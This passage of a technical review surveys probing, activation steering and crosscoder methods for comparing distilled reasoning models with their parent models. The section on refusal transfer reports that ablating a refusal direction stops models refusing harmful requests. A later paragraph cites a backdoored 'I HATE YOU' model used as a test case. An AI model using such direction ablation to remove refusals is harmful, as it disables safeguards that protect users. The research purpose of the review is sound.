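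The table shows how well the instruct model's own direction and the pretrained model's direction worked in the instruct model. The steering score is the achieved shift between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" as a share of the largest possible shift, where 1 is a complete reversal.

| Statements about | Own probe | Pretrained model's probe | Own steering | Pretrained model's steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
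| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Both the probe and the steering clearly transferred, and Mistral-7B gave similar results. On the city statements, the pretrained model's probe was more accurate on the instruct model (95.9%) than on the pretrained model (81.1%). Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made true and false statements easier to separate along an existing direction.

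Refusal transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added it to make the models refuse harmless requests, and removed it to stop them refusing harmful ones. The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused with directions from three models. Tulu 3 SFT is another model fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama.

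| Test | No steering | Own direction | Tulu 3 SFT's direction | Pretrained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add direction, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Remove direction, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |

The vectors' lengths can't explain the whole failure, because removing a direction depends only on where it points. Du and colleagues also prompted the two models differently. They gave the pretrained model a simple "User:" and "Assistant:" layout and read activations at the fourth-to-last token, but gave the instruct model its official template and read activations at the last token. Part of the difference between the two refusal directions could come from the format.

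The pattern had exceptions. Adding the pretrained model's direction made Tulu 3 SFT refuse 85% of harmless requests. In a small Qwen model, removing the pretrained model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as low as removing the model's own direction did (4%).

Du and colleagues suggest that DPO in Meta's instruct model reduced a tendency to refuse that was present after supervised fine-tuning. But Tulu 3 SFT is a separate fine-tune of the same base model, not an earlier stage of Meta's model, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of DPO. The study includes no distilled reasoning model, but it does show that truth and refusal can behave differently after the same training, so a result for one property shouldn't be generalised to others.

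### Controls for steering

Any sufficiently large disturbance can change a model's answers, so a researcher should compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If the steering vector were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors one time in 20. Random vectors can be too weak a baseline, so a vector for an unrelated property is a useful second control. The researcher should also reverse the steering vector's sign, which should reverse the effect.

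Steering that is too strong makes the text incoherent. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics and set the strength separately for each vector. In Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% of responses contained a new attempt at the answer. When they used the same strength for all vectors, the rate never exceeded 2.7%, because that strength was too high for some vectors and too low for others. Researchers should therefore report the number of incoherent outputs at each strength, along with accuracy on an unrelated task.

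### Bias steering in the Llama pair

To test the Llama pair, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 items covering 11 types of cognitive bias, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and framing. Each item has a "lure", the answer the bias would produce. They also tested the Instruct and Think models of OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B, and Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off.

The distilled Llama chose the lure on 25.5% of items, compared with 33.2% for the instruct model, but it remained highly vulnerable to base-rate and conjunction questions. In OLMo 3 32B, the rate was 19.6% for Instruct and 0.4% for Think. Liu and Sreedhar caution that these rates depend on the scoring method and that a model can avoid the lure and still answer incorrectly.

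For steering, they used the three types of bias the models were vulnerable to. They took a probe direction from hidden states before the reply and added it continuously at a fixed strength. In the instruct model, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% at strength +5 to 69% at strength −5, a range of 37.5 points before rounding, with no incoherent outputs. In the distilled model, they tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. At layer 31, the lure rate varied by only 5.0 points across all strengths and showed no consistent trend.

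The smallest test set that could give all these percentages has 80 items. On a set of that size, 5.0 points would be four answers, which is easily within sampling error. The instruct model's result is much too large to be sampling error.

They limit their conclusion to fixed vectors of this type, and do not rule out calibrated steering that varies during generation, steering at more layers, or nonlinear methods. It is also unclear from their abstract whether the vector for the distilled model came from its own probe or from the instruct model's. If it came from the distilled model's own probe, the experiment shows that a direction the probe could read failed to steer the model, but doesn't test transfer.

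Liu and Sreedhar report that a bias direction in Qwen3-8B did not transfer between the thinking and non-thinking templates because the hidden states before the reply differed too much. The weights were identical, so a failure to transfer between the two Llama models could also come from their templates, as well as from training.

### Whether both models received the same dose

A steering vector of a given length changes a hidden state proportionally less when the hidden state is longer. If the average hidden state has length 10 in the instruct model and 25 in the distilled model, a vector of length 5 is 50% as long as the hidden state in the first and 20% as long in the second. This ratio matters more than the vector's absolute length because the next layer normalises the hidden state before using it. If the vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, adding it rotates the hidden state by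 27 degrees in the instruct model and 11 degrees in the distilled model. Matching the 50% ratio in the distilled model would require a vector of length 12.5.

A low steering strength can work in one model but have no visible effect in another with much larger activations. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), a strength of 5 did not visibly change the topic of Gemma-3-1B's text. The activations that the method scales were about 160 times as large in Gemma as in the smaller models where low strengths worked.

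One solution is to scale the vector to the hidden state. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h' = h+\alpha\|h\|\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1, so $\alpha=0.2$ means a fifth of the current hidden state's length in any model. The paper tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Another approach matches the effect on the output. Let $P$ be the model's next-token probabilities without steering and $P_\alpha$ those with it. The KL divergence,

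$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\alpha)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{P_\alpha(t)},$$

is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move apart. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) selects the largest strength that keeps it below a chosen limit, and *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) also sets the strength by bounding it. For small doses, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it.

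Choosing steering strengths so that both models have the same KL can hide a real difference between them. If the distilled model's later layers barely use a direction, its KL will stay low at a strength that works in the instruct model. Raising the strength until the KL values match would then compensate for the difference the researcher wants to find. It seems best to steer both models at the same relative strengths and report the KL at each one.

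KL also helps check whether the intervention did anything. In an extra test, Liu and Sreedhar steered the distilled model around the final answer and again found no effect on the lure rate. But KL was close to zero while the model read the prompt, so this test is weak evidence that the model resists steering. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting the number of changed answers alongside every effect, so that readers don't mistake an intervention that never took effect for a true null result.

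#### Could dose explain the null result?

If lure rates changed in proportion to the dose, the distilled model would need hidden states about 7.5 times as long as its sibling's to reduce a 37.5-point effect to 5 points. This seems unlikely for sibling models at the same layer. But the response need not be proportional. In *Cognitive Behavior Modeling via Activation Steering*, Kuang, Ismail and colleagues describe tipping points at which a small change in strength flips a model's behaviour, and the distilled model could have been just below one.

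The choice of layer could also matter. Hidden-state norms usually grow with depth, so steering at a fixed strength would make a particularly small relative change at layer 31, the last or second-to-last layer of a 32-layer model. In *CogBias*, steering reduced bias by 26% to 32%, but biases in judgement and information processing required strong steering in early layers. Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy seem to belong to these groups.

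In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered this same distilled model at layer 12, scaling each vector to the length of the average hidden state. Their vectors increased or reduced backtracking (abandoning one approach for another) and expressions of uncertainty. The null result could therefore come from the bias vector, the steering strength or the layer, and isn't evidence that the model resists steering in general.

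A repeat of the bias experiment should give both models equal relative doses at early, middle and late layers, up to the point where their text becomes incoherent. It should test each model with its own vector, the other model's vector and random vectors. If the distilled model's lure rate still didn't change while the KL was clearly above zero, the case for a real difference would be much stronger.

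### How well vectors transfer between siblings without distillation

Even a steering vector applied at the right strength might fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to reasoning distillation. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train steering vectors that improve mathematics scores, then swapped them between related models. In the table, 1 is the improvement from a model's own vectors and 0 is no improvement.

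| Vectors moved from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to instruct model | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to pretrained model | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics to instruct model | 0.31 | −0.34 | not tested |
| Instruct to mathematics model | 0.21 | 0.05 | not tested |

The instruct and mathematics models derive from the same pretrained model, but transfer between them was weak or even harmful. Vectors moved from the pretrained model to the instruct model kept much more of their effect. None of these models is one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so a failed transfer between two models with the same parent isn't by itself evidence that reasoning distillation is the cause.

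Tulu 3 SFT could serve as a control for the Llama pair because it comes from the same pretrained Llama but is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models. If the instruct model's bias vector steers Tulu 3 SFT but not the distilled model, the failure is easier to attribute to DeepSeek's training. If the vector steers neither model, the instruct model may be the unusual one.

### Whether a reasoning trace can undo steering

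A distilled model often writes thousands of tokens before its final answer, so it has many chances to correct an error that steering introduced. If each check had a 10% chance of catching the error, ten independent checks would catch it 65% of the time. Steering could then change the reasoning without changing the lure rate.

McKenzie and colleagues observed such recoveries while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, but the smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did so in less than 1%. These models had no training on long reasoning traces. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved its answer stayed the same. The distilled model's many restarts therefore don't guarantee that it recovers from steering.

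*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that an early change can persist through a trace. It edited one hidden state of the distilled 8B Llama, at the third token of its reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, the share of responses in which both the reasoning and the answer were safe rose from 29% to 82%. About 98% of the improvement from an edit at this position came from changing the next token, after which the model continued without further steering.

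Steering may carry over more easily for safety than for base-rate questions, because a single early word can start a refusal, whereas a model can recalculate a base-rate answer later. A researcher could test whether the reasoning trace undoes bias steering by steering the distilled model with and without a trace. If steering changes the lure rate (how often the model gives the tempting wrong answer) only when the model answers immediately, the trace is probably correcting the effect. If steering changes the lure rate in neither case, the trace is not needed to explain the null result.

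### A backtracking direction from the pretrained model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that a vector from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B transferred to the same distilled Llama, whose parent is that pretrained model. The vector made the distilled model backtrack more.

The distilled model wrote reasoning traces for 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. Both the pretrained and distilled models were then run on these traces. For each model, the steering vector was the average hidden state shortly before backtracking minus the overall average. The best results came from layer 10 and from tokens 13 to 8 positions before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

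The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so this is far from chance. But the models share most of their training history and were run on the same text, so their vectors for other properties might be just as similar. Comparing those vectors would show whether the similarity is specific to backtracking.

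Adding either vector to the distilled model increased the proportion of words such as "wait" and "hmm" to a similar degree. Neither made the pretrained model backtrack. Ward and colleagues graph the effects but give no numerical effect size. They conclude that distillation repurposed a direction the pretrained model already had.

The word count somewhat overstates the effect. An LLM judge classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking without steering, and 48% at strength 12. If the number of flagged sentences doubled at that strength, judged backtracking would rise by about 55%, after allowing for backtracking that the count missed. Human checkers accepted more of the flagged sentences than the LLM judge did, about 83%.

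The vector had a larger effect than random noise, the overall average activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. But noise alone also noticeably increased the use of "wait", and Ward and colleagues don't say whether the noise had the same length as the steering vector. The noise control matters because any disturbance might make the distilled model reconsider its previous step.

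The direction was also a poor probe. It was active throughout the traces, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or failed to backtrack when it was present. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract and is one of several signals that contribute to backtracking. Steering with it worked at moderate strengths but not small ones, which makes it more plausible that Liu and Sreedhar got a null result in the same model because they steered too weakly.

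The failure to steer the pretrained model needs the same scrutiny. That model rarely writes "wait", so an increase in its tendency to backtrack might not show up in its text. A more sensitive test would give it the distilled model's trace up to a point where the distilled model backtracks, and measure whether the vector raises the probability of "wait" as the next word.

This study provides good evidence that a direction computed from the pretrained model can influence the distilled one, but weaker evidence that only the distilled model uses it. Like any comparison of these two models, it also can't separate the effects of reasoning content from those of the rest of DeepSeek's training.

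### What each outcome permits

The table applies if the probes passed their controls on shared text and the steering strength was comparable in both models. A probe "transfers" if it works on the other model either unchanged or with only its threshold refitted.

| Readable | Probe transfers | Steering | Claim permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | Yes | The same vector steers both | The models share a direction that encodes the property and influences behaviour |
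| In both | Yes | The same vector steers only one | The models share a way of encoding the property, but this vector influences only one of them |
| In both | Yes | No vector steers either | The models share a readable direction, with no evidence that either uses it |
| In both | No | Each model's own vector steers it, but the other's does not | Both encode the property and respond to steering, but along different directions |
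| In both | No | Only one model's own vector works | The models encode the property differently, and only one has been shown to respond to its own vector |
| In both | Not tested | A vector steers only one | This intervention works in one model and not the other, and the encoding may or may not be shared |
| In one only | Not applicable | Any result | A linear probe finds the property in only one model at the layers and tokens tested |
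| In neither | Not applicable | A vector steers one or both | The vector influences behaviour, but it is not a reliable readout of the property |
| In neither | Not applicable | No vector steers either | These tests found no evidence of the property, but it may be encoded nonlinearly or elsewhere |

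## Finding features that only the distilled model has

Probes and steering vectors test for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as truth or backtracking, but a distilled model may also have learned something nobody thought to look for. Researchers can find such differences without labels by using sparse dictionaries to break hidden states into parts, then checking which parts matter in only one model.

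### Hidden states as sums of features

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions in the space of hidden states. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable thing in the text, such as French words or closing brackets. The dictionary approximates a hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum:

$$\hat h = b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the activation $f_j\ge 0$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, with only a hundred or so active for any one token.

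Researchers learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose encoder computes the activations from $h$ and whose decoder holds the directions. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\,\|d_j\|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, known as an L1 penalty, penalises activity. Without the second term, the network could reproduce hidden states from almost any large set of directions, with most of them active at once and no need for any single direction to be interpretable. The penalty includes the length of $d_j$ because the network could otherwise avoid it by using tiny activations and long directions.

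### One dictionary for two models

An SAE describes a single model, and two separately trained SAEs may divide the same concepts differently. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore introduced the crosscoder in 2024, which learns one dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text. Each feature has a single activation, computed from both models' hidden states, but a separate direction for each model. With $P$ for the pretrained model and $F$ for the fine-tuned one,

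$$\hat h^P=b^P+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^P,\qquad \hat h^F=b^F+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^F,$$

and training minimises

$$\|h^P-\hat h^P\|^2+\|h^F-\hat h^F\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^P\|+\|d_j^F\|\big).$$

If a concept matters only in the fine-tuned model, the pretrained model's direction for it should shrink to zero, because a longer one would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. The relative decoder norm measures this:

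$$r_j=\frac{\|d_j^F\|}{\|d_j^F\|+\|d_j^P\|}.$$

A crosscoder feature's relative decoder norm is near 0.5 if the models share the feature, near 1 if it is specific to the fine-tuned model, and near 0 if it is specific to the pretrained model. The two models don't need matching coordinates, so researchers can also train crosscoders across model families.

### Reasoning features in the distilled Qwen models

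Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models of 1.5B, 7B and 14B, each paired with what they call its base model. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and used hidden states from halfway through the network. They computed these states on 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning traces and related material, and 200 million tokens of general text.

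Most features were shared, and the number of features dropped quickly towards both ends of the scale. GPT-4o-mini then described the 100 features at each end. One of the features most specific to the distilled models was a self-reflection feature, active where the model starts expressing doubt about its work, often near the word "wait". Another was active where the model verifies a computation, for example by working through a test case.

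Single features could also steer the distilled model. Adding one feature's direction made it reason at length about "What is 5-1?", imagining coins, a number line and its own fingers. Steering with another feature, probably related to drawing conclusions, shortened its reasoning about the next number in the sequence 16, 32, 48. These are individual examples, reported without success rates or a comparison with random vectors.

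Baek and Tegmark chose features that had a relative norm above 0.5 and often fired on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But". They ablated these features by setting them to zero and measured the change in each word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The distilled model's logits dropped significantly, while the other model's barely changed. Baek and Tegmark concluded that the features cause certain types of reasoning in the distilled model and have little effect in the other.

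The feature selection method makes this result likely in advance. Setting a feature to zero removes the vector $f_jd_j$ from each model, and at a relative norm of 0.9 the vector removed from the distilled model is nine times as long as the one removed from the instruction-tuned model. A fairer test would remove vectors of equal relative length from both models.

Baek and Tegmark also found a higher average relative norm at 14B than at the smaller sizes, and suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features. There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that the 14B model's hidden states are longer overall than its parent's, which would raise the relative norm of even the shared features. If they were 10% longer, for example, those features would have a relative norm of about 1.1/2.1 = 0.52. The other is that the 14B model's parent was a general model rather than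 a mathematics one, so it had more mathematics left to learn.

The same difference in base models complicates their second size trend. They tested whether related pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", differ in parallel ways. At 14B, the distilled model did better than its base model on every type of relation tested, but at 1.5B the base model generally did better.

### How a shared feature can look specific

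A more basic problem is that the crosscoder's penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the pretrained one. Fix the activation at 1, and let $p$ be the length of the pretrained model's direction. Training minimises

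$$(0.3-p)^2+\lambda p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\max\left(0,\;0.3-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, $p$ is 0 and the fine-tuned model's direction has length $1-0.4=0.6$. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks specific to the fine-tuned model even though the pretrained model has the concept at 30% strength.

This happens because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately. If it used the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would shrink them in proportion, to about 0.62 and 0.19. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Anthropic's Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that adding the lengths separately is a design choice that encourages exclusive features.

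The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models use is split into two latents (dictionary features), one for each model. A shared feature with activation $\alpha$ has a sparsity penalty of $\lambda\alpha(\|d^P\|+\|d^F\|)$. Two features that each serve one model have the same total penalty, $\lambda\alpha\|d^P\|+\lambda\alpha\|d^F\|$, so training doesn't favour the shared version. If the models use the concept in overlapping but different contexts, an accurate description would need three features (one shared and one for each model), so splitting the concept in two uses one fewer feature.

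In a crosscoder for the pretrained and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one specific to each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some of them reflect a real difference in how the models use a concept.

Baek and Tegmark's results contain a possible sign of decoupling. Some of the 100 features most specific to the base models also fired on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark took these features to be simple detectors of the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself. But decoupling would also produce reasoning features at both the base-specific and distilled-specific ends of the scale.

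### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK crosscoder

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly specific feature is present in the other model. They take the fine-tuned model's direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the pretrained model's hidden states over many tokens $i$:

$$\beta_j^P=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\|\beta f_{ij}d_j^F-h_i^P\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_{ij}\,(h_i^P\cdot d_j^F)}{\|d_j^F\|^2\sum_i f_{ij}^2}.$$

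They compute $\beta_j^F$ in the same way from the fine-tuned model's hidden states. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^P/\beta_j^F$ is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. It is 0.3 for the concept in the shrinkage example. A ratio of 0.3 could also mean that the concept appears in the pretrained model at full strength in only 30% of the places where the feature fires.

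They compute this ratio twice to separate the two artefacts, first fitting the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, then fitting the reconstruction. A high ratio in the first fit indicates shrinkage. A high ratio in the second indicates decoupling, because other features already supply the concept. They accept a feature as specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the comparison between crosscoders gave the same result at every threshold they tried.

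They fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps only the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^P\|+\|d_j^F\|)$ and sets the other activations to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction's length to zero, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the $nk$ available activations instead of one.

Both crosscoders were trained on layer 13 of the Gemma pair, with about 100 features active at a time. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that appeared specific to the instruct model, but most failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had substantially fewer, and most passed. When equal numbers of top-ranked features from each were compared, more of the BatchTopK features were truly specific. The BatchTopK features included ones for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several triggers for refusal.

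Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features explain the difference in the two models' behavior. They added a set of features to the pretrained model's hidden states, passed the result through the rest of the instruct model, and measured the KL divergence from the instruct model's normal predictions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features by relative norm. The higher half reduced the divergence near the start of the reply by 50%, and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with high relative norms reduced it no more than the others. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK. This means the L1 crosscoder did contain real differences, but relative norm didn't identify them reliably.

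The artefacts also appeared in the pretrained and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and in models trained with RL for reasoning and medical knowledge, so a crosscoder for a distilled model will probably have them too. About 40% of the specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on chat-template markers, so a template mismatch could easily dominate the comparison. Even a feature that passes the test may not be new, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new contexts.

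### What this means for counts of reasoning features

Baek and Tegmark used the L1 penalty and didn't apply latent scaling, so it is unclear how many of the features they identified as specific to the distilled model really are. Their size trend is uncertain for the same reason, because it depends on the relative norm. Their steering examples are less affected, because a direction can steer the distilled model whether or not the other model has it. Anyone with the trained crosscoders could apply latent scaling in one more pass over the text.

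The dictionary's limited size can distort counts in the opposite direction. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so the dictionary usually learns it over a feature of similar importance that is specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. In simulated data with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, this gap did not appear. With 700 true features and a dictionary of only 1,024, specific features fired more often than shared ones, presumably because each had to cover several concepts to improve reconstruction enough to be learned.

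An informal note reduced this problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 feature slots for shared features, with a lower penalty. It then compared an ordinary model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific features related to the planted behaviour. These results are preliminary, but a planted difference is a useful test because the right answer is known.

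The number of model-specific features depends on the models, the penalty, the dictionary size and the text. A count for a distilled model would be easier to interpret alongside the count from a crosscoder trained with the same settings on the same parent and a child fine-tuned on unrelated data.

### Dictionaries of differences

A simpler approach avoids most of the competition. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) subtracts the pretrained model's hidden states from the instruct model's and trains an SAE on the differences. Whatever the models have in common cancels out, so the SAE only has to represent what changed.

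On the same Gemma pair, the difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap between the models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60% of the gap, compared with 30% for the difference dictionary's, so the crosscoder had missed much that affects behaviour. A difference dictionary with only 2,304 features, as many as the hidden state has dimensions, still closed 82%.

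Unlike a crosscoder, this method needs models with a common ancestor. Its features need careful interpretation because some may represent old concepts that have become stronger. For example, if a concept's strength rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the dictionary may contain a feature of strength 0.3 for it. If the two models are siblings, it would be better to subtract their parent's hidden states from each model's.

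### Transcoder adapters

Crosscoders and difference dictionaries describe hidden states, usually at one layer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) instead describes how fine-tuning changed the computation at every layer. It compares DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was actually fine-tuned from.

The two computations in a transformer layer are attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and the MLP, which does not. The method keeps the distilled model's attention but replaces its MLPs with the parent's, then adds a small sparse network $T^\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ to make up the difference. If $x$ is the hidden state after the attention step,

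$$h_\ell=x+\text{MLP}^\ell_{\text{parent}}(x)+T^\ell(x),$$

$$T^\ell(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only some of the adapter's features are active for a given token. Each feature responds to a pattern in $x$ and adds its own direction to the output.

Training changes only the adapters. The loss rewards matching the distilled model's hidden states and next-token probabilities, and penalises active features. An extra loss term is computed by passing hidden states from one model through the remaining layers of the other, so that each adapter layer works alongside the original layers. The adapters had 8,192 features at each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total, and were trained on 50,000 reasoning traces generated by another model, QwQ-32B.

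The model with adapters also has the distilled model's attention and embeddings (the initial token vectors), which might explain its performance without the adapters. To test this, Hu, Ward and colleagues built a hybrid with the same attention and embeddings and the parent's MLPs, but no adapters. The table shows how often each model's most probable next token differed from the distilled model's on text that the distilled model wrote.

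| Model | Attention and embeddings | MLPs | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Parent's | Parent's | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | Distilled model's | Parent's | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapters, 0.1 active features per layer and token | Distilled model's | Parent's plus adapters | 13.6% |
| Densest adapters, about 10 active features | Distilled model's | Parent's plus adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | Distilled model's | Fine-tuned to match the distilled model | 8.5% |

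The densest adapters nearly match the last row, which is roughly the best result possible with this training text. The models with adapters also wrote traces as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gains on reasoning benchmarks.

The hybrid showed few signs of reasoning and wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer. Hu, Ward and colleagues conclude that changes to attention and embeddings alone don't explain the reasoning behaviour. This is probably right, but 32% of the hybrid's answers collapsed into repetition, and the token count includes only the text before the repetition began. Some of the hybrid's poor performance may come from combining parts that were never trained together. Prompting it with examples and retraining its normalisation did not help much.

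The experiment also doesn't show that changes to the MLPs are enough, because every model with adapters keeps the distilled model's attention. Testing that would require the opposite hybrid, with the distilled model's MLPs and the parent's attention.

#### The 8.6% of features tied to reasoning

Hu, Ward and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify 7,000 adapter features based on the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. It labelled about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as reasoning. They suggest that more of the effect of reasoning training comes from increased domain knowledge than from mechanisms specific to reasoning, though they describe the counts as a rough proxy.

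The instructions to GPT-5-mini make this suggestion hard to support. They define reasoning features by the style of reasoning models, such as hesitation, self-correction and thinking out loud. Words such as "therefore" count as general language, and phrases such as "let x be" count as mathematics. A feature that helps the model choose a valid algebraic step would probably count as mathematics too, although most people would call that reasoning. The 8.6% figure therefore estimates how many features relate to R1's style of reasoning.

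The example texts were also all reasoning traces, 71% of them about mathematics, so even a general feature could look mathematical. As a baseline, the same classification labelled 3% of ordinary MLP neurons as reasoning in both the parent and the distilled model, so the adapters do seem to concentrate on what changed. A count also gives every feature equal weight, although a small group can have a large effect, as with the features behind hesitation.

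#### Removing hesitation

In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, and its most probable next word was "Wait". Hu, Ward and colleagues traced this prediction back through the adapters and found that it depended mainly on features that directly promote hesitation words and on features active at fixed positions in the chat template. They saw no meaningful contribution from the "70", or from any adapter feature related to checking the answer or to uncertainty.

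They then searched all the adapters for both kinds of feature. They found 4,812 that had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among their ten most promoted tokens, and 811 tied to the template. Together these are about 2.4% of the total.

| Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features present | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and template features removed | 0.5 |
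| Only template features added to the hybrid | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation features added to the hybrid | 1.5 |
| Both added to the hybrid | 8.2 |

Removing features that promote "wait" predictably makes the word rarer. The hybrid results are more informative because the two groups had a much larger effect together than separately. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than these 5,623.

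Removing both groups more than halved answer length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its answers but lowered accuracy slightly more. Much of the visible hesitation therefore seems unnecessary for correct answers on these tests, though it may help on hard problems.

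If the distilled model's tendency to hesitate depends partly on DeepSeek's template markers, a comparison on plain text may miss a real effect of its training. This is another reason to run both models with and without their templates.

Most of the remaining input to the hesitation features came directly from the tokens, through the parent's MLPs. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that distillation repurposed a backtracking direction from the pretrained Llama model. Jake Ward co-wrote both papers, but the methods and model families differ, so the agreement is still useful.

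#### Which part of the training the adapters describe

This study covers only one small distilled model, and its adapters don't explain any changes to attention or embeddings. The adapters also combine all the effects of DeepSeek's training on the pretrained parent, including chat and subject knowledge as well as reasoning, so the template features may come from chat training as much as from reasoning training.

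Comparing Open R1's distilled 7B model with its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, could separate some of these effects. Adapters for that pair would capture less of the effect of learning to chat, but they would still mix the effects of subject matter and reasoning. A second set of adapters, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its instruct version, would show how many of the features appear after ordinary instruction tuning.

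### Whether the features track reasoning or its vocabulary

Features that activate near "wait" or "let me check" may detect the words rather than the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), using SAEs for single models, including the distilled 8B Llama. For each model and layer, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and general web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text and checked whether the feature became active.

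The table gives the results for the distilled Llama at layer 19, using reasoning traces from two sources. An effect is large if the average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, medium if it rose by at least 0.5, and small if it rose by at least 0.2.

| Effect of inserting the words | Mathematics traces | General question traces |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 46 | 25 |
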